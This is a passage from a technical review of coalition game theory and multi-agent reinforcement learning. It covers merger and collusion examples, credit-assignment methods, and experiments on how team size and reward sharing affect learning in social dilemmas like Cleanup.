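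Unequal shares can also hold a larger coalition together without any waste. Suppose the trio of A, B and C still splits its 8 evenly, but pairs must divide their 6 into 4 and 2. A gets the 4 when paired with B, B when paired with C, and C when paired with A. One member of every pair then receives 2, less than the 2.67 it gets in the trio, so no pair will leave. The trio is core stable and produces 8. If the trio earned only 5, each member would get 1.67 and every pair would want to leave. Agents would then keep leaving one pair to form another, and no partition would be stable.

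A fixed sharing rule can therefore stop the bargaining, but the loss in the first example came from combining equal sharing with members' freedom to leave in groups and to shut others out. Designers of coalition-forming agents would have to choose the rules for entry and exit along with the rule for sharing.

### Firms that merge

A coalition's value often depends on what the players outside it do, whereas in the games so far it was fixed. The standard example is a market with few firms. Suppose three identical firms can produce a good at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity they sell. Each firm chooses its quantity to maximize its own profit, given what the others produce. In equilibrium, each firm produces 3 units, the price is 3, and each firm earns a profit of 9.

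Now two of them merge and act as one firm. The results follow from the formula that Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980), in *Losses from Merger*, derived for markets of this kind:

| | Price | Profit of each merging firm | Profit of each outsider | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 3 | – | 9 | 27 |
| Two firms merge | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| All three merge | 6 | 12 | – | 36 |

The two firms that cooperate earn less as a result, while the firm that stays out earns much more. (If the price is instead 1 minus the total quantity, the profits 9, 8 and 16 become 1/16, 1/18 and 1/9.)

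The loss comes from the outsider's response. Before the merger, the two firms sold 6 units between them. Once merged, they take into account that each unit lowers the price for both, so they would cut back to 4.5 if the outsider kept selling 3. Their joint profit would then rise from 18 to 20.25. But the higher price leads the outsider to sell more. In the new equilibrium, the outsider and the merged firm sell 4 units each, and the merged firm's profit is only 16. It would earn more if it could commit to selling 6 as before, but given what the outsider sells, it does better by cutting back.

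In general, if k of n firms merge, they gain only when

1/(n − k + 2)² > k/(n + 1)².

Salant and colleagues show that a merger of less than 80% of the firms in a market lowers its members' combined profit, however many firms there are. With five firms, a merger of four breaks even. With ten, a merger of eight still loses, and nine must join for it to be profitable. These results assume identical firms with constant costs that compete by choosing quantities. Savings from merging could outweigh the loss. If firms compete by setting prices instead, mergers are profitable for their members, though outsiders gain even more.

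Whether a larger coalition would last depends on what a member expects to happen after it leaves. In the merger of all three, each firm earns 12. A firm that leaves earns 16 if the other two stay merged but only 9 if they separate. The other two would prefer to separate, since that raises their profits from 8 to 9 each. A firm that foresaw this would stay, while a short-sighted one would leave. Because a lone firm's profit depends on what the others do, no single number v(S) can describe it. Abe and Funaki (2018), in *The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities*, study a version of the core that takes the short-sighted view, in which those left behind stay together. They apply it to public goods and shared resources as well as to firms, and call it the most myopic of the versions that game theorists have defined. Under this view, each of the three firms could demand 16, or 48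 in total, from a merger that earns 36.

Cooperation among the firms, known in competition law as a cartel, hurts the buyers, who are not in the table, in every case. Their gain from the market, measured as what they would have been willing to pay beyond the price, falls from 40.5 to 32 when two firms merge. The buyers lose 8.5, while the three firms together gain 5. When all three firms merge, the buyers' gain falls to 18.

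### Drivers who collude

Coalitions on a road network can do similar harm. *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* adopts a model introduced by Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler, in which members of a coalition choose their routes to minimize their combined travel time and ignore everyone else's. Suppose two drivers can each take a side road or a main road. The side road takes 5 minutes for one car and 10 minutes each for two. Three other drivers can only use the main road, which takes 8 minutes each with three cars, 12 with four and 16 with five. If the two drivers act separately, both take the side road for 10 minutes each, because a driver who switched alone would take 12. The total for all five drivers is 44 minutes. If the two form a coalition, one of them switches to the main road, which cuts their combined time from 20 minutes to 17 but raises the total for all five to 53.

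If the two collude, they send one car to the main road. Their combined time falls from 20 minutes to 17, and the driver who got the faster trip can compensate the other. The three outsiders now need 12 minutes each instead of 8, so the total for all five drivers rises to 53 minutes. Hayrapetyan and colleagues use the term "price of collusion" for the factor by which coalitions can worsen the overall result, and they found games in which it has no upper limit.

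A coalition can also make everyone better off. Suppose 40 drivers each choose between a road that takes as many minutes as it has cars and one that always takes 40. Acting alone, they can all end up on the first road and take 40 minutes each. If 20 of them form a coalition, they minimize their average time by sending 10 of their cars to the second road. The members then average 35 minutes and the outsiders take 30. Everyone gains, but the outsiders gain most, as in the public goods game. Hayrapetyan and colleagues found that cooperation always improves the overall result in some games where all drivers have the same routes to choose from and each is a negligible part of the traffic. In the harmful case, the coalition could move its congestion onto a road that the others could not avoid.

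A rise in rewards inside a coalition is therefore poor evidence that cooperation has helped the population. An experimenter also has to measure the rewards of outsiders and of anyone affected who is not an agent in the game, such as the buyers.

### Known values and kept promises

Most of this theory assumes that agents know what every coalition would earn. Thirty agents can form more than a billion coalitions, and a learning agent only finds out about those it has been in. The rewards it learns from also depend on chance and on how well its partners have learned so far. In Cleanup, a coalition may earn very little when it first forms, even if it would do well once its members divided the cleaning and picking. Agents that judge it by those early rewards could abandon it before they learn to work together.

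The theory also assumes that a coalition carries out its plan. Two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma can earn 8 between them, so v = 8 for the pair, but either can still defect after the pair forms. Agents need a contract or a sharing rule that makes cooperation worthwhile, or a way to punish a member who breaks the agreement.

Some game theorists have modelled how agents reach an agreement. Serrano describes a procedure by Perry and Reny (1994) in which anyone may propose a coalition and a division at any moment, and the coalition leaves with its reward if all its members accept. If the game and all its smaller versions have a non-empty core, a class of equilibria of this procedure leads to exactly the divisions in the core. The agents in this model know all the coalition values and reason perfectly. Montero and Possajennikov (2022) assume less of the players, who start with demands. A randomly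 chosen player then adjusts its demand to what it can currently get, with occasional random changes. This is closer to trial and error, but the coalition values are still given in advance. Agents that learn to make offers or contracts in simulations have to discover those values while their own behaviour is changing them.

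## Learning theory: why larger teams are harder to learn in

Game theory favours large teams for agents that put no weight on their own reward, because a larger team keeps more of the benefit of cooperating. That calculation assumes that each agent knows what its actions are worth, but a learning agent has to work this out from the rewards it receives. In their 2023 paper on learning in teams, Radke and colleagues argue that having a few teammates makes it easier for an agent to discover that work that brings no direct reward is useful, but that with many teammates it can hardly see the effect of its own actions.

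### Reward at the moment of unpaid work

Radke and colleagues give an example with two states, a switch state and a reward state. At each step, an agent either stays put or moves to the other state. Visiting the switch state earns nothing but turns on a signal. While the signal is on, an agent that visits the reward state earns r. Collecting the reward turns the signal off, so an agent has to visit the switch state again before another reward is available. They call the visit to the switch state a reward-causing state-action pair, meaning an action that may earn nothing itself but makes a reward available elsewhere. Cleaning the river in Cleanup is another example.

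A lone agent does best by alternating between the switch and the reward state, which earns it r every second step. To learn this, it has to connect a step that gives no reward with the reward one step later. If two agents form a team, with one staying at the switch and the other at the reward state, together they earn r at every step. Each gets r/2 per step, the same average as a lone agent that alternates perfectly. But the agent at the switch receives its share in the same step as it does its work, so it doesn't have to learn from a delayed reward.

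Theorem 1 in the paper is that environments exist in which a larger team makes such a reward more likely. If each teammate is away from the reward state with probability ζ, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of the n − 1 teammates is there is

1 − ζⁿ⁻¹.

With ζ = 1/2, this probability is 50% in a team of two, 88% in a team of four and 97% in a team of six. The average reward grows more slowly. Each teammate who collects adds r/n to the team reward, so the agent at the switch receives (r/2) × (n − 1)/n on average. This approaches r/2 as the team grows, reaching half of that limit with one teammate and three quarters with three.

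The theorem concerns how often a reward arrives, but an agent cannot learn which action to prefer from that alone. The reward must also depend on what the agent does. If five teammates move between the two states at random, there is a 97% chance that at least one is at the reward state, and the same chance that at least one is at the switch. When a teammate is already at the switch, another visit adds nothing, and the team would earn more if the agent went to collect. The agent still receives its share of the team reward, so it may conclude that its visit was useful. Radke and colleagues found that agents in their larger teams visited the switch too often, which resembles the surplus of cleaners in Cleanup.

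### How averaging hides an agent's own effect

To describe the opposite effect, Radke and colleagues adapt a measure from earlier work on single agents. Let Z be the return, the total reward that follows an action. The information gained from action a in state s is

I(s, a) = D( p(Z | s, a) ‖ p(Z | s) ).

Here p(Z | s, a) is the distribution of returns after that action, and p(Z | s) is the distribution after the agent's usual mix of actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero and the agent can learn nothing about the action from its return. For a member of a team, Z is the team's return.

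The paper defines an environment as information-sparse if, under the agents' initial policies, the average of I is at most a small number ε, or its variance across states and actions is at most a small number μ. In either case, the agent receives about the same reward whatever it does.

Radke and colleagues prove that the team reward approaches the mean reward of a single agent as the team grows (Lemma 1). The proof treats the members' rewards as independent draws from one distribution, so high and low rewards increasingly cancel out. The information in the team reward then falls to zero (Theorem 2). Since the first few teammates help and a very large team leaves nothing to learn from, they infer that some team size is best. They propose choosing the largest team size n for which the average information still exceeds a threshold ε and its variance still exceeds a threshold μ. Both thresholds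 depend on the environment and nobody knows how to calculate them in advance, so the rule does not give a specific team size.

The proof of Theorem 2 has a gap. It equates the information with the entropy of the team reward, which measures how unpredictable that reward is, and this entropy need not fall to zero. Suppose each member tosses a coin to choose between an action that pays 1 and an action that pays 0. The entropy of the average is 1 bit for a single agent, 1.5 bits for a pair and 2.7 bits for a team of ten. It rises because the average can take more values. (The proof uses the entropy formula for a continuous normal distribution, which drops below zero and keeps falling as the variance shrinks.)

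In this example, the conclusion still holds for the information that matters to a learner, which is information about its own action. By this reference's own calculation, the team reward carries 1 bit about the action of a lone agent, 0.5 bits about each member's action in a pair, and 0.08 bits about each member's action in a team of ten. A larger team's reward carries more information in total, but that information is spread across so many agents that each can learn less about its own action.

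### How many trials an agent needs

A simpler calculation, also this reference's own, shows why agents need more experience to learn in larger teams. Suppose one action earns an agent one point more than another, and every member's reward also varies at random with a standard deviation of one point. In a team of n, the better action raises the team's average reward by 1/n. The random variations partly cancel, but the standard deviation of the average only falls to 1/√n. The effect of the better action therefore shrinks faster than the noise, which makes it harder to detect.

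Averaging over k trials of each action reduces the noise further. For the difference between the two actions to be twice its standard error, the agent needs k = 8n trials of each:

| Team size | Effect on team reward | Noise in one trial | Effect divided by noise | Trials of each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 32 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 800 |

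The number of trials needed to learn grows in proportion to team size. In the two-state example, the help from teammates levels off after the first few, so a small team could do better than a large one. It is therefore plausible that the best team size lies between the smallest and largest possible, though the two theorems do not prove that this holds in every environment.

A proof from 2005 gives a similar growth rate even without noise. Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, consider n agents that each have one right action, which pays 1, and one wrong action, which pays 0. A learner controls all of them but sees only their average reward. That average can take just n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different histories, while the learner has to find one good policy among 2ⁿ combinations. In the worst case it needs at least

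(0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

trials to come close to the best policy. This is 7 trials for 100 agents and about 2,800 for 100,000. If the learner sees each agent's own reward and each agent affects only a few neighbours, the number of trials it needs can grow as slowly as log n. The difficulty in their example therefore comes from the averaging, because the individual rewards contain all that the learner needs.

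Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured the noise directly. In their one-step game, each agent places a unit of demand on one of several resources, and all agents share the cost of congestion. They compared single-sample estimates of the policy gradient, the direction in which learning pushes a policy, with the gradient itself. The variance of the estimates rose nearly linearly, from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500.

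### Where the argument holds

In Lemma 1 the variance of the team reward shrinks with team size, whereas in Yang and Liu's game the variance of the gradient grows. The two results are compatible because the scale of the reward is arbitrary. Multiplying the average reward by √n would undo the shrinkage in Lemma 1, and many optimizers make such adjustments automatically. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) point out in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that AdamW, a widely used optimizer, divides each component of an update by its typical size. Small rewards are therefore not an obstacle in themselves. But rescaling multiplies the effect of an action and the noise by the same factor, so the ratio of effect to noise still falls as 1/√n.

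Lemma 1 also requires teammates' rewards to be independent. If something like a bad harvest moves all rewards together, the noise never averages out, the lemma fails, and learning becomes even harder. With a correlation of ρ between any two members' rewards, the number of trials in the table becomes 8n × [1 + ρ(n − 1)]. For a team of 100 and a correlation of just 0.1, it rises from 800 to about 8,700. Agents that can observe the common cause may avoid most of this increase by comparing their reward with what is normal under those conditions.

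Teammates' rewards can also rise and fall together because they all depend on one agent's action, and in that case a larger team may make learning easier. If an agent turns on the switch when nobody else would, and all its teammates are waiting at the reward state, the team reward rises by r × (n − 1)/n, which grows with n. The table instead assumes that an action changes the team's total reward by a fixed amount. This assumption fits picking an apple better than cleaning a river on which everyone depends, although extra cleaners soon add little.

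Radke and colleagues go further and argue that agents in a large team may never reach the best joint policy, even with unlimited computing power. Their theorem does not support this for any fixed team size. If an action has some effect on the team reward, an agent will detect it after enough trials, provided its teammates' behaviour stays the same. But independent learners change their behaviour as they learn. In a team of 25, an agent needs 200 trials of each action, and the other 24 may have changed their policies before it finishes.

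### Giving each member its own credit

All this applies to agents that learn separately from a single averaged reward. A designer who controls the whole team can instead train the agents centrally, using every agent's observations and actions, and still let each act on its own afterwards. Radke and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can work well in fully cooperative groups.

One family of methods, value decomposition, learns how the team's expected return depends on separate values for each agent's action. In the notation of *Where Paths Collide*, a survey of multi-agent pathfinding from 2025, value decomposition networks (VDN) simply add them up:

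Q(team) = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ.

QMIX replaces the sum with a learned function that never decreases when any agent's value rises. Each agent can then choose the action with its own highest value, and together these choices give the team's highest estimated value.

This rule excludes some simple problems. Suppose two agents earn 1 if exactly one of them cleans, and nothing otherwise. Cleaning is then the better choice for an agent only if its partner picks apples. Neither a sum nor a QMIX function can represent this if an agent cannot see what its partner is doing. QMIX may still learn one of the two good combinations, but its estimates for some of the others will be wrong. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a fix for this kind of limitation. In its tests on the combat game StarCraft II, with teams of 5, 10 and 20, plain QMIX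 sometimes learned quickly at first but often ended up uncompetitive.

Counterfactual baselines assign credit more directly. In COMA, a method from 2018, a central network estimates the team's return for the actions taken and for each alternative action of one agent, holding the others' actions fixed. Suppose the estimate is 10 if the agent cleans and 6 if it picks, and the agent currently does each half the time. Its baseline is the average, 8, so it gets a credit of +2 for cleaning and −2 for picking. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the agent's own action leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, so a good baseline helps only by reducing noise.

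Other methods base each agent's credit on its Shapley value. They need estimates of what many different groups of agents could achieve, and the system has to learn these estimates on top of whatever else it is learning.

### Credit based on the nucleolus

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the nucleolus in place of the Shapley value. One set of networks estimates the value of each agent's action, and another network estimates what any group of agents could achieve by itself. For each group C, the method calculates an excess:

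excess of C = estimated value of C alone − sum of the values credited to its members.

The excess is the margin from coalition theory with its sign reversed, so a large excess means the group receives too little credit. Training adds a penalty based on the largest excess and adjusts the penalty's weight more slowly than it updates the agents' values. Unlike the full nucleolus, the practical algorithm works only on the largest excess.

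Li and colleagues first tested this with eight predators chasing four prey. A capture took at least two predators and paid the whole group 10 points. Their method learned quickly, but QMIX had the best final performance, with captures after about 25 turns. They then used six StarCraft maps, with these approximate final win rates in per cent:

| Map | Agents | Nucleolus | VDN | QMIX | Weighted QMIX | SHAQ (Shapley) |
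|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 | near 100 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 | near 100 | near 100 | near 100 | near 100 | 60 at most |
| 2s3z | 5 | near 100 | 85 | 80 | near 100 | 45 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | near 100 | under 40 | near 100 | under 40 | 70 |
| corridor | 6 | over 90 | near 80 | under 20 | under 20 | under 20 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 8 | near 80 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The nucleolus method did at least as well as its rivals on every map, and its lead was clearest on the map with eight agents. It also won less often on that map than on any other, but the maps differ in too many ways to attribute this to team size. VDN, the simplest rival, came second on the two maps with the most agents, but *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that VDN failed to scale in complex StarCraft battles. These rankings may therefore depend heavily on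 the maps and on how carefully researchers tune each method.

Li and colleagues describe the groups that attack the same enemy as coalitions. In this report's terms, they are parts of one team, because every agent trains on the same overall reward and none can leave. Estimating what groups could achieve also gets harder as the number of groups grows, and Li and colleagues leave larger populations to future work.

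### Whether better credit removes the advantage of small teams

Tests with different numbers of agents suggest that value decomposition only partly solves the problem. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that QMIX and a more flexible successor, QPLEX, tended to settle on worse policies as agents were added, and performed much worse than methods that train a policy alongside a value estimate. In *PairVDN* (2025), the methods tested performed similarly on a jumping task with 8 agents, but with 16, QMIX became unstable and independent learners became ineffective. *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) reports that QMIX's return fell from 3.25 with two robots to 1.45 with six, despite twice as much training. The six-robot warehouse was also larger, so this drop is weak evidence about the effect of team size alone.

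More direct estimates of each agent's contribution look better. Ben-Gal and Tong trained small language models to solve school mathematics problems. Each agent proposed an answer, a router picked one, and only that answer earned a reward. Their contribution signal estimates how much the expected reward would change if an agent were absent. Its noise was 0.41 times the noise under shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine.

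This made no detectable difference to training with three agents. With nine agents, those trained on a contribution signal beat those trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. When Ben-Gal and Tong doubled the learning rate that worked best for shared reward, 4 of 10 agents trained on shared reward ended up clearly worse than before training, while none of those trained on the contribution signal did. The problem was unusually simple in one respect, because the nine agents answered separately and the router chose among them at random.

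Another way to estimate an agent's credit is to replay a decision several times with different choices. In *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which covers teams of 2 to 10 language-model agents, the noise in this estimate depended on the number of replays per decision and how much the later results varied, but not directly on the number of agents. Every decision needs its own replays, however, so a larger team will still need more replays in total if it makes more decisions. Many real situations also cannot be replayed.

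Yang and Liu are more pessimistic about existing methods, arguing that value decomposition and counterfactual credit still leave noise that grows with the number of agents because both start from the shared return. But the noise need not grow if, for example, each agent affects only two neighbours, because an exact comparison of the results with and without that agent cancels out everyone else's rewards. A network trained on the shared return may not make this comparison accurately.

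Their solution uses an engineering model to define a desirable state of the whole system, such as a balanced load across servers. Each agent learns partly from whether its action moved the system towards that state. On a task of assigning jobs to servers, this method and two standard ones performed about equally with two agents. With ten agents, it scored −9.7, while a method with a central value estimate scored −29.4 and independent learners scored −28.7 (higher is better). It also trained successfully with 1,500 agents, but it requires an engineering model, which few social dilemmas have.

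Some credit-assignment methods recreate small teams inside a large one. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) reduces noise by dropping the rewards of teammates that an agent's action does not affect. Willis and colleagues' study of a ring of players led to much the same advice, based on incentives rather than noise.

The decisive test would be to train the same population in a social dilemma twice, once as a single team with good individual credit and once as several small teams with plain averaging. Neither Li and colleagues nor Ben-Gal and Tong made that comparison. The available results suggest that better credit can make larger teams workable, and the best team size found with plain averaging may be too small for agents trained with better credit. But central training requires one designer with access to every agent's learning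 process. Agents that belong to different owners may have only their payments to learn from, and averaging over a larger group still makes learning harder for them.

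## Simulations with fixed teams

Until about 2022, researchers who trained agents in social dilemmas usually assumed that a population could do no better than under full common interest, where every agent receives the population's average reward. Nobody gains by free-riding under that arrangement, so sharing anything less looked like a compromise. The early studies that researchers cite for this view support the weaker claim that agents do better when their rewards depend at least partly on one another's.

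### Early studies of prosocial agents

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies the Stag Hunt, an easier game than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players either hunts a stag or forages. Foraging always gives the same modest reward. Hunting gives a larger reward if both players hunt, but a player that hunts alone gets hurt. Selfish players can settle on hunting together, because neither gains by leaving the hunt. But learning agents often end up foraging, because even a little doubt about the partner makes it the safer choice.

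Peysakhovich and Lerer call an agent prosocial if its partner's reward also counts in its objective:

objective = (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward.

At α = 1/2, an agent counts its partner's reward as much as its own. Suppose hunting together gives each player a reward of 2, foraging gives 1 and hunting alone gives −1. A selfish agent should hunt only if it expects its partner to hunt with a probability of at least 2/3. At α = 1/2 the threshold drops to 1/3, because the agent also counts the harm to a partner that it leaves to hunt alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that if just one of the two players has a high enough α, their model of learning settles only on both hunting. In their simulations of this game, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial.

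Prosocial agents were less reliable in groups of five. When four agents each hunted only with a fifth, central agent, making the central agent prosocial helped a lot, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when everyone hunted with everyone. In another game, five agents each chose how much effort to put into a project, and the lowest effort determined its success. Even when all five were prosocial, they coordinated poorly. Sharing rewards does not remove the bad equilibria of this game, because an agent that raises its effort alone lowers its own payoff without improving the project. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warned that where an agent has little effect on others' payoffs, prosocial rewards add noise and may slow learning.

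In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used Cleanup, drawing five players at a time from a population of 50. Each agent learned from its own apples plus an extra reward, which a small neural network calculated from all five players' recent earnings. While the agents learned, an evolutionary process slowly altered the networks and copied the successful ones.

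The outcome depended on how Wang and colleagues measured success. When each agent had its own network and the evolutionary process favoured networks whose owners earned the most, the group's reward in Cleanup stayed near zero, the same as without any extra reward. The agents learned to keep the river clean when all five players used one network and the process favoured networks that raised the group's total. After examining the evolved networks, Wang and colleagues concluded that in Cleanup it was enough for an agent to find other agents' rewards rewarding.

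This is good evidence for some reward sharing, but not for full common interest. Agents always received the full reward for their own apples plus the evolved reward, and Wang and colleagues did not train agents on the population's average reward alone. They also argued that nobody can work out the best balance between individual and group reward in advance for every environment.

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents different preferences about how rewards are distributed in a group. Agents trained in mixed populations developed better policies than agents trained in uniform ones. Radke and colleagues cite this paper and work by Wang and colleagues for the claim that agents earn the most in Cleanup when they all pursue the group's reward. But the advantage of mixed populations is hardly evidence that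 every agent should have the same objective.

### Thirty agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In 2022, Radke and colleagues tested intermediate levels between individual reward and full common interest. In the first of their two experiments, 30 agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma as individuals, as one team, or in equal-sized teams of 2 to 15. Cooperation had a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, 5 or 10. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action and the agent usually picks the action with the higher estimate. They ran each setting five times, for a million episodes per run.

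Agents in teams always earned more than individuals. With a benefit of 2, reward rose and fell roughly with the incentives to cooperate. With a benefit of 5 or 10, every team structure earned about as much as the single team of 30, even where the incentive thresholds favoured defection.

In five teams of six, agents cooperated with teammates almost from the start, whatever the benefit. They learned to defect against outsiders when the benefit was 2 and to cooperate with them when it was 5. The cooperation with outsiders is odd, because the team loses 1 and gains nothing when a member helps an outsider.

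In a follow-up with 25 agents, Radke and colleagues offered a hypothesis. Sharing reduces the variance of the rewards that follow an action, they suggested, and meetings with teammates send a strong signal in favour of cooperation. A comparison of the size of the two signals, which is not in either paper, supports the second part. For a team of six, cooperating changes the team reward by these amounts:

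| Benefit b | With a teammate, (b − c)/6 | With an outsider, −c/6 | What agents learned to do with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.17 | −0.17 | Defect |
| 5 | +0.67 | −0.17 | Cooperate |
| 10 | +1.50 | −0.17 | Cooperate |

The incentive to defect on outsiders is the same in all three rows, while the incentive to cooperate with teammates grows with the benefit. An agent uses one network for all its partners, so what it learns about teammates can affect its estimates for outsiders. A larger benefit also adds noise, because the agent's reward varies more with what its partners do. Both effects make it harder for the agent to detect the small gain from defecting on outsiders.

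Better learners would probably defect on other teams. Agents cannot recognise individual partners. They see team numbers, so they could in principle learn to punish another team as a whole, but defecting on outsiders brings a higher reward whether or not those outsiders cooperate. Agents that estimated each case accurately would therefore help only teammates, and with five teams and a benefit of 5 their average reward would fall to 0.8 per meeting, as in the earlier example. Cooperation between the teams seems to depend on a weakness of the learners, so improving the learning algorithm could end it.

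In a third study, from 2023, Radke and colleagues tested a more extreme case, with two teams of varying size and teammates meeting in only 3% of encounters. Agents with a single teammate still learned to cooperate and earned high rewards. In teams of 30, average reward approached 2, which is what agents earn by choosing at random. Radke and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning in a large team, which seems right. But what these agents failed to learn was mostly to defect, so the population might have earned less if they had learned more from their rewards.

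In the 25-agent study, Radke and colleagues also varied the sharing weights. They divided the agents into five teams and trained them with 21 combinations of weights on own, team and population reward, in steps of 0.2. They repeated this in nine environments, which combined three costs of cooperating with three probabilities of meeting a teammate. Agents trained only on team reward learned to cooperate in five of the nine.

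When the cost was 1, cooperation also persisted when the agent's own reward had a weight of 0.2, and it was more common if the remaining 0.8 went to the team than to the population. Incentives can explain this difference. Cooperating with a teammate changes the agent's objective by −0.2 + 0.8 × 4/5 = +0.44 if the 0.8 goes to a team of five. If it goes to a population of 25 instead, cooperating with anyone changes the objective by −0.2 + 0.8 × 4/25 = −0.07, so the agent does better by defecting.

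### Six agents in Cleanup

The second experiment of 2022 used Cleanup, where agents have to learn what cooperation involves. Radke and colleagues compared six individuals, three teams of two, two teams of three, and one team of six. They trained the six agents eight times per setting, for 160 million steps each time, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far a policy can change in one update.

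| Team structure | Usual division of labour | Population reward |
|---|---|---|
| Six individuals | One cleans, five pick | Lowest |
| Three teams of two | Two clean, four pick | Highest, about equal with two teams of three |
| Two teams of three | Two clean, four pick | Highest, about equal with three teams of two |
| One team of six | Four clean, two pick | High, but below both of the smaller sizes |

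The team of six did well compared with the individuals, but it used too many cleaners. In two of its eight runs, three agents cleaned and three picked. Radke and colleagues then varied how fast apples grew and how much waste the river could hold before growth stopped. The best division remained two cleaners and four pickers, and the smaller teams still did best.

With two teams of three, each team can supply one cleaner and two pickers. Three teams of two cannot divide the work as evenly. Two of these teams had one cleaner and one picker each, while both members of the third picked apples, free-riding on the other teams' cleaning. This did little damage because the river needed only two cleaners, and the population still earned more than it did under full common interest.

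### A little self-interest

The 2023 study of sharing weights repeated the Cleanup experiment with three teams of two, using the same 21 combinations as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. All six agents had the same weights in any one run. Radke and colleagues report the following mean rewards per agent for four of the combinations:

| Own reward | Team | Population | Mean reward | Compared with full common interest |
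|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 | – |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 | +33% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 | +30% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 | +8% |

Agents that learned only from their own reward did worst. Agents with any of the five best combinations of weights earned at least 30% more than agents with full common interest. The best combination put a weight of 0.2 on own reward and 0.8 on the population. The other four put most of the weight on the team, and one of them put all of it there.

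The four team-weighted combinations are next to one another on the grid that Radke and colleagues searched, which makes it less likely that their high scores came from lucky runs. The best combination has no immediate neighbours in the top five. Each of the 21 averages comes from only eight runs, so the highest is probably partly due to chance. The finding that some self-interest helps is therefore better supported than the exact weights or the score of 305.5.

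Radke and colleagues cite a similar finding from a different kind of task. As they describe it, Durugkar, Liebman and Stone found in 2020 that a group working on a single joint task did best when its members also kept some individual preferences about how to do it. Full alignment was therefore not the best training objective in either setting.

Division of labour explains most of the differences between the four combinations. Under full common interest, four agents cleaned and the other two picked a little over 700 apples each. With a weight of 0.2 on own reward and 0.8 on the population, two agents cleaned and four picked about 600 each. The split was the same with the 0.8 on the team instead. When the weight on own reward rose to 0.4, only one team kept a full-time cleaner. A second agent cleaned some of the time but also tried to pick, and the four main pickers got just over 400 apples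 each.

These apple counts come from single runs that Radke and colleagues chose as typical. Four agents with 600 apples each would give the six agents an average of 400, well above the reported averages of 305.5 and 299.4 across all eight runs. Some of the other runs therefore probably went worse, and the division into two cleaners and four pickers may have been less consistent than it appears in the charts.

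Radke and colleagues describe the four cleaners under full common interest as stuck in a local minimum, but the apple counts imply that their behaviour was not even a Nash equilibrium. Two cleaners kept the river clean enough for four pickers to collect 600 apples each, so three cleaners could surely support three pickers at the same rate. If any one of the four cleaners had switched to picking, the group's total would have risen from about 1,400 apples to at least 1,800, and every agent's reward from about 233 to at least 300. Since each cleaner would have gained by switching alone, incentives cannot explain why all four kept cleaning.

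The weights affect both how clearly an agent sees the results of its own picking and how much it gains from cleaning. The next table shows how much an agent's objective rises for each apple. The calculation, which is not from the paper, assumes that the extra apples from cleaning are split equally among four pickers, one of whom is the cleaner's teammate.

| Weights | Apple that the agent picks | Extra apple that its cleaning produces | Extra apples needed to make up for one unpicked |
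|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on population | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 0.2 on own reward, 0.8 on population | 0.33 | 0.13 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 on own reward, 0.8 on team | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 0.4 on own reward, 0.6 on team | 0.70 | 0.075 | 9.3 |

Full common interest gives exactly the right incentive, because an agent values an apple equally whoever eats it. But picking an apple then has the smallest effect on the agent's own objective. Moving 0.2 of the weight from the population to the agent itself doubles that effect. In the last row, an agent sees the result of its picking clearly, but cleaning has to produce more than nine apples to make up for each one it gives up. The mean rewards fit this pattern. Agents in the first row learned badly despite their good incentives, and agents in the last row cleaned too little because they gained too little from it.

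### Teams of different sizes without outsiders

In the 2022 experiments, smaller teams also meant more teams, so the effects of team size and competition between teams could not be separated. In their 2023 study of team size, in every environment except the Prisoner's Dilemma, Radke and colleagues trained a single team with no outsiders and varied only its size.

The simplest environment extends the example with a switch and a reward that Radke and colleagues used for their theorems. It adds two useless states, and 10% of moves take the agent to the wrong place. Agents chose actions at random 30% of the time to explore. Radke and colleagues ran 50 trials of 1,000 episodes each and compared the team's reward with the most a team of that size could earn if nothing went wrong.

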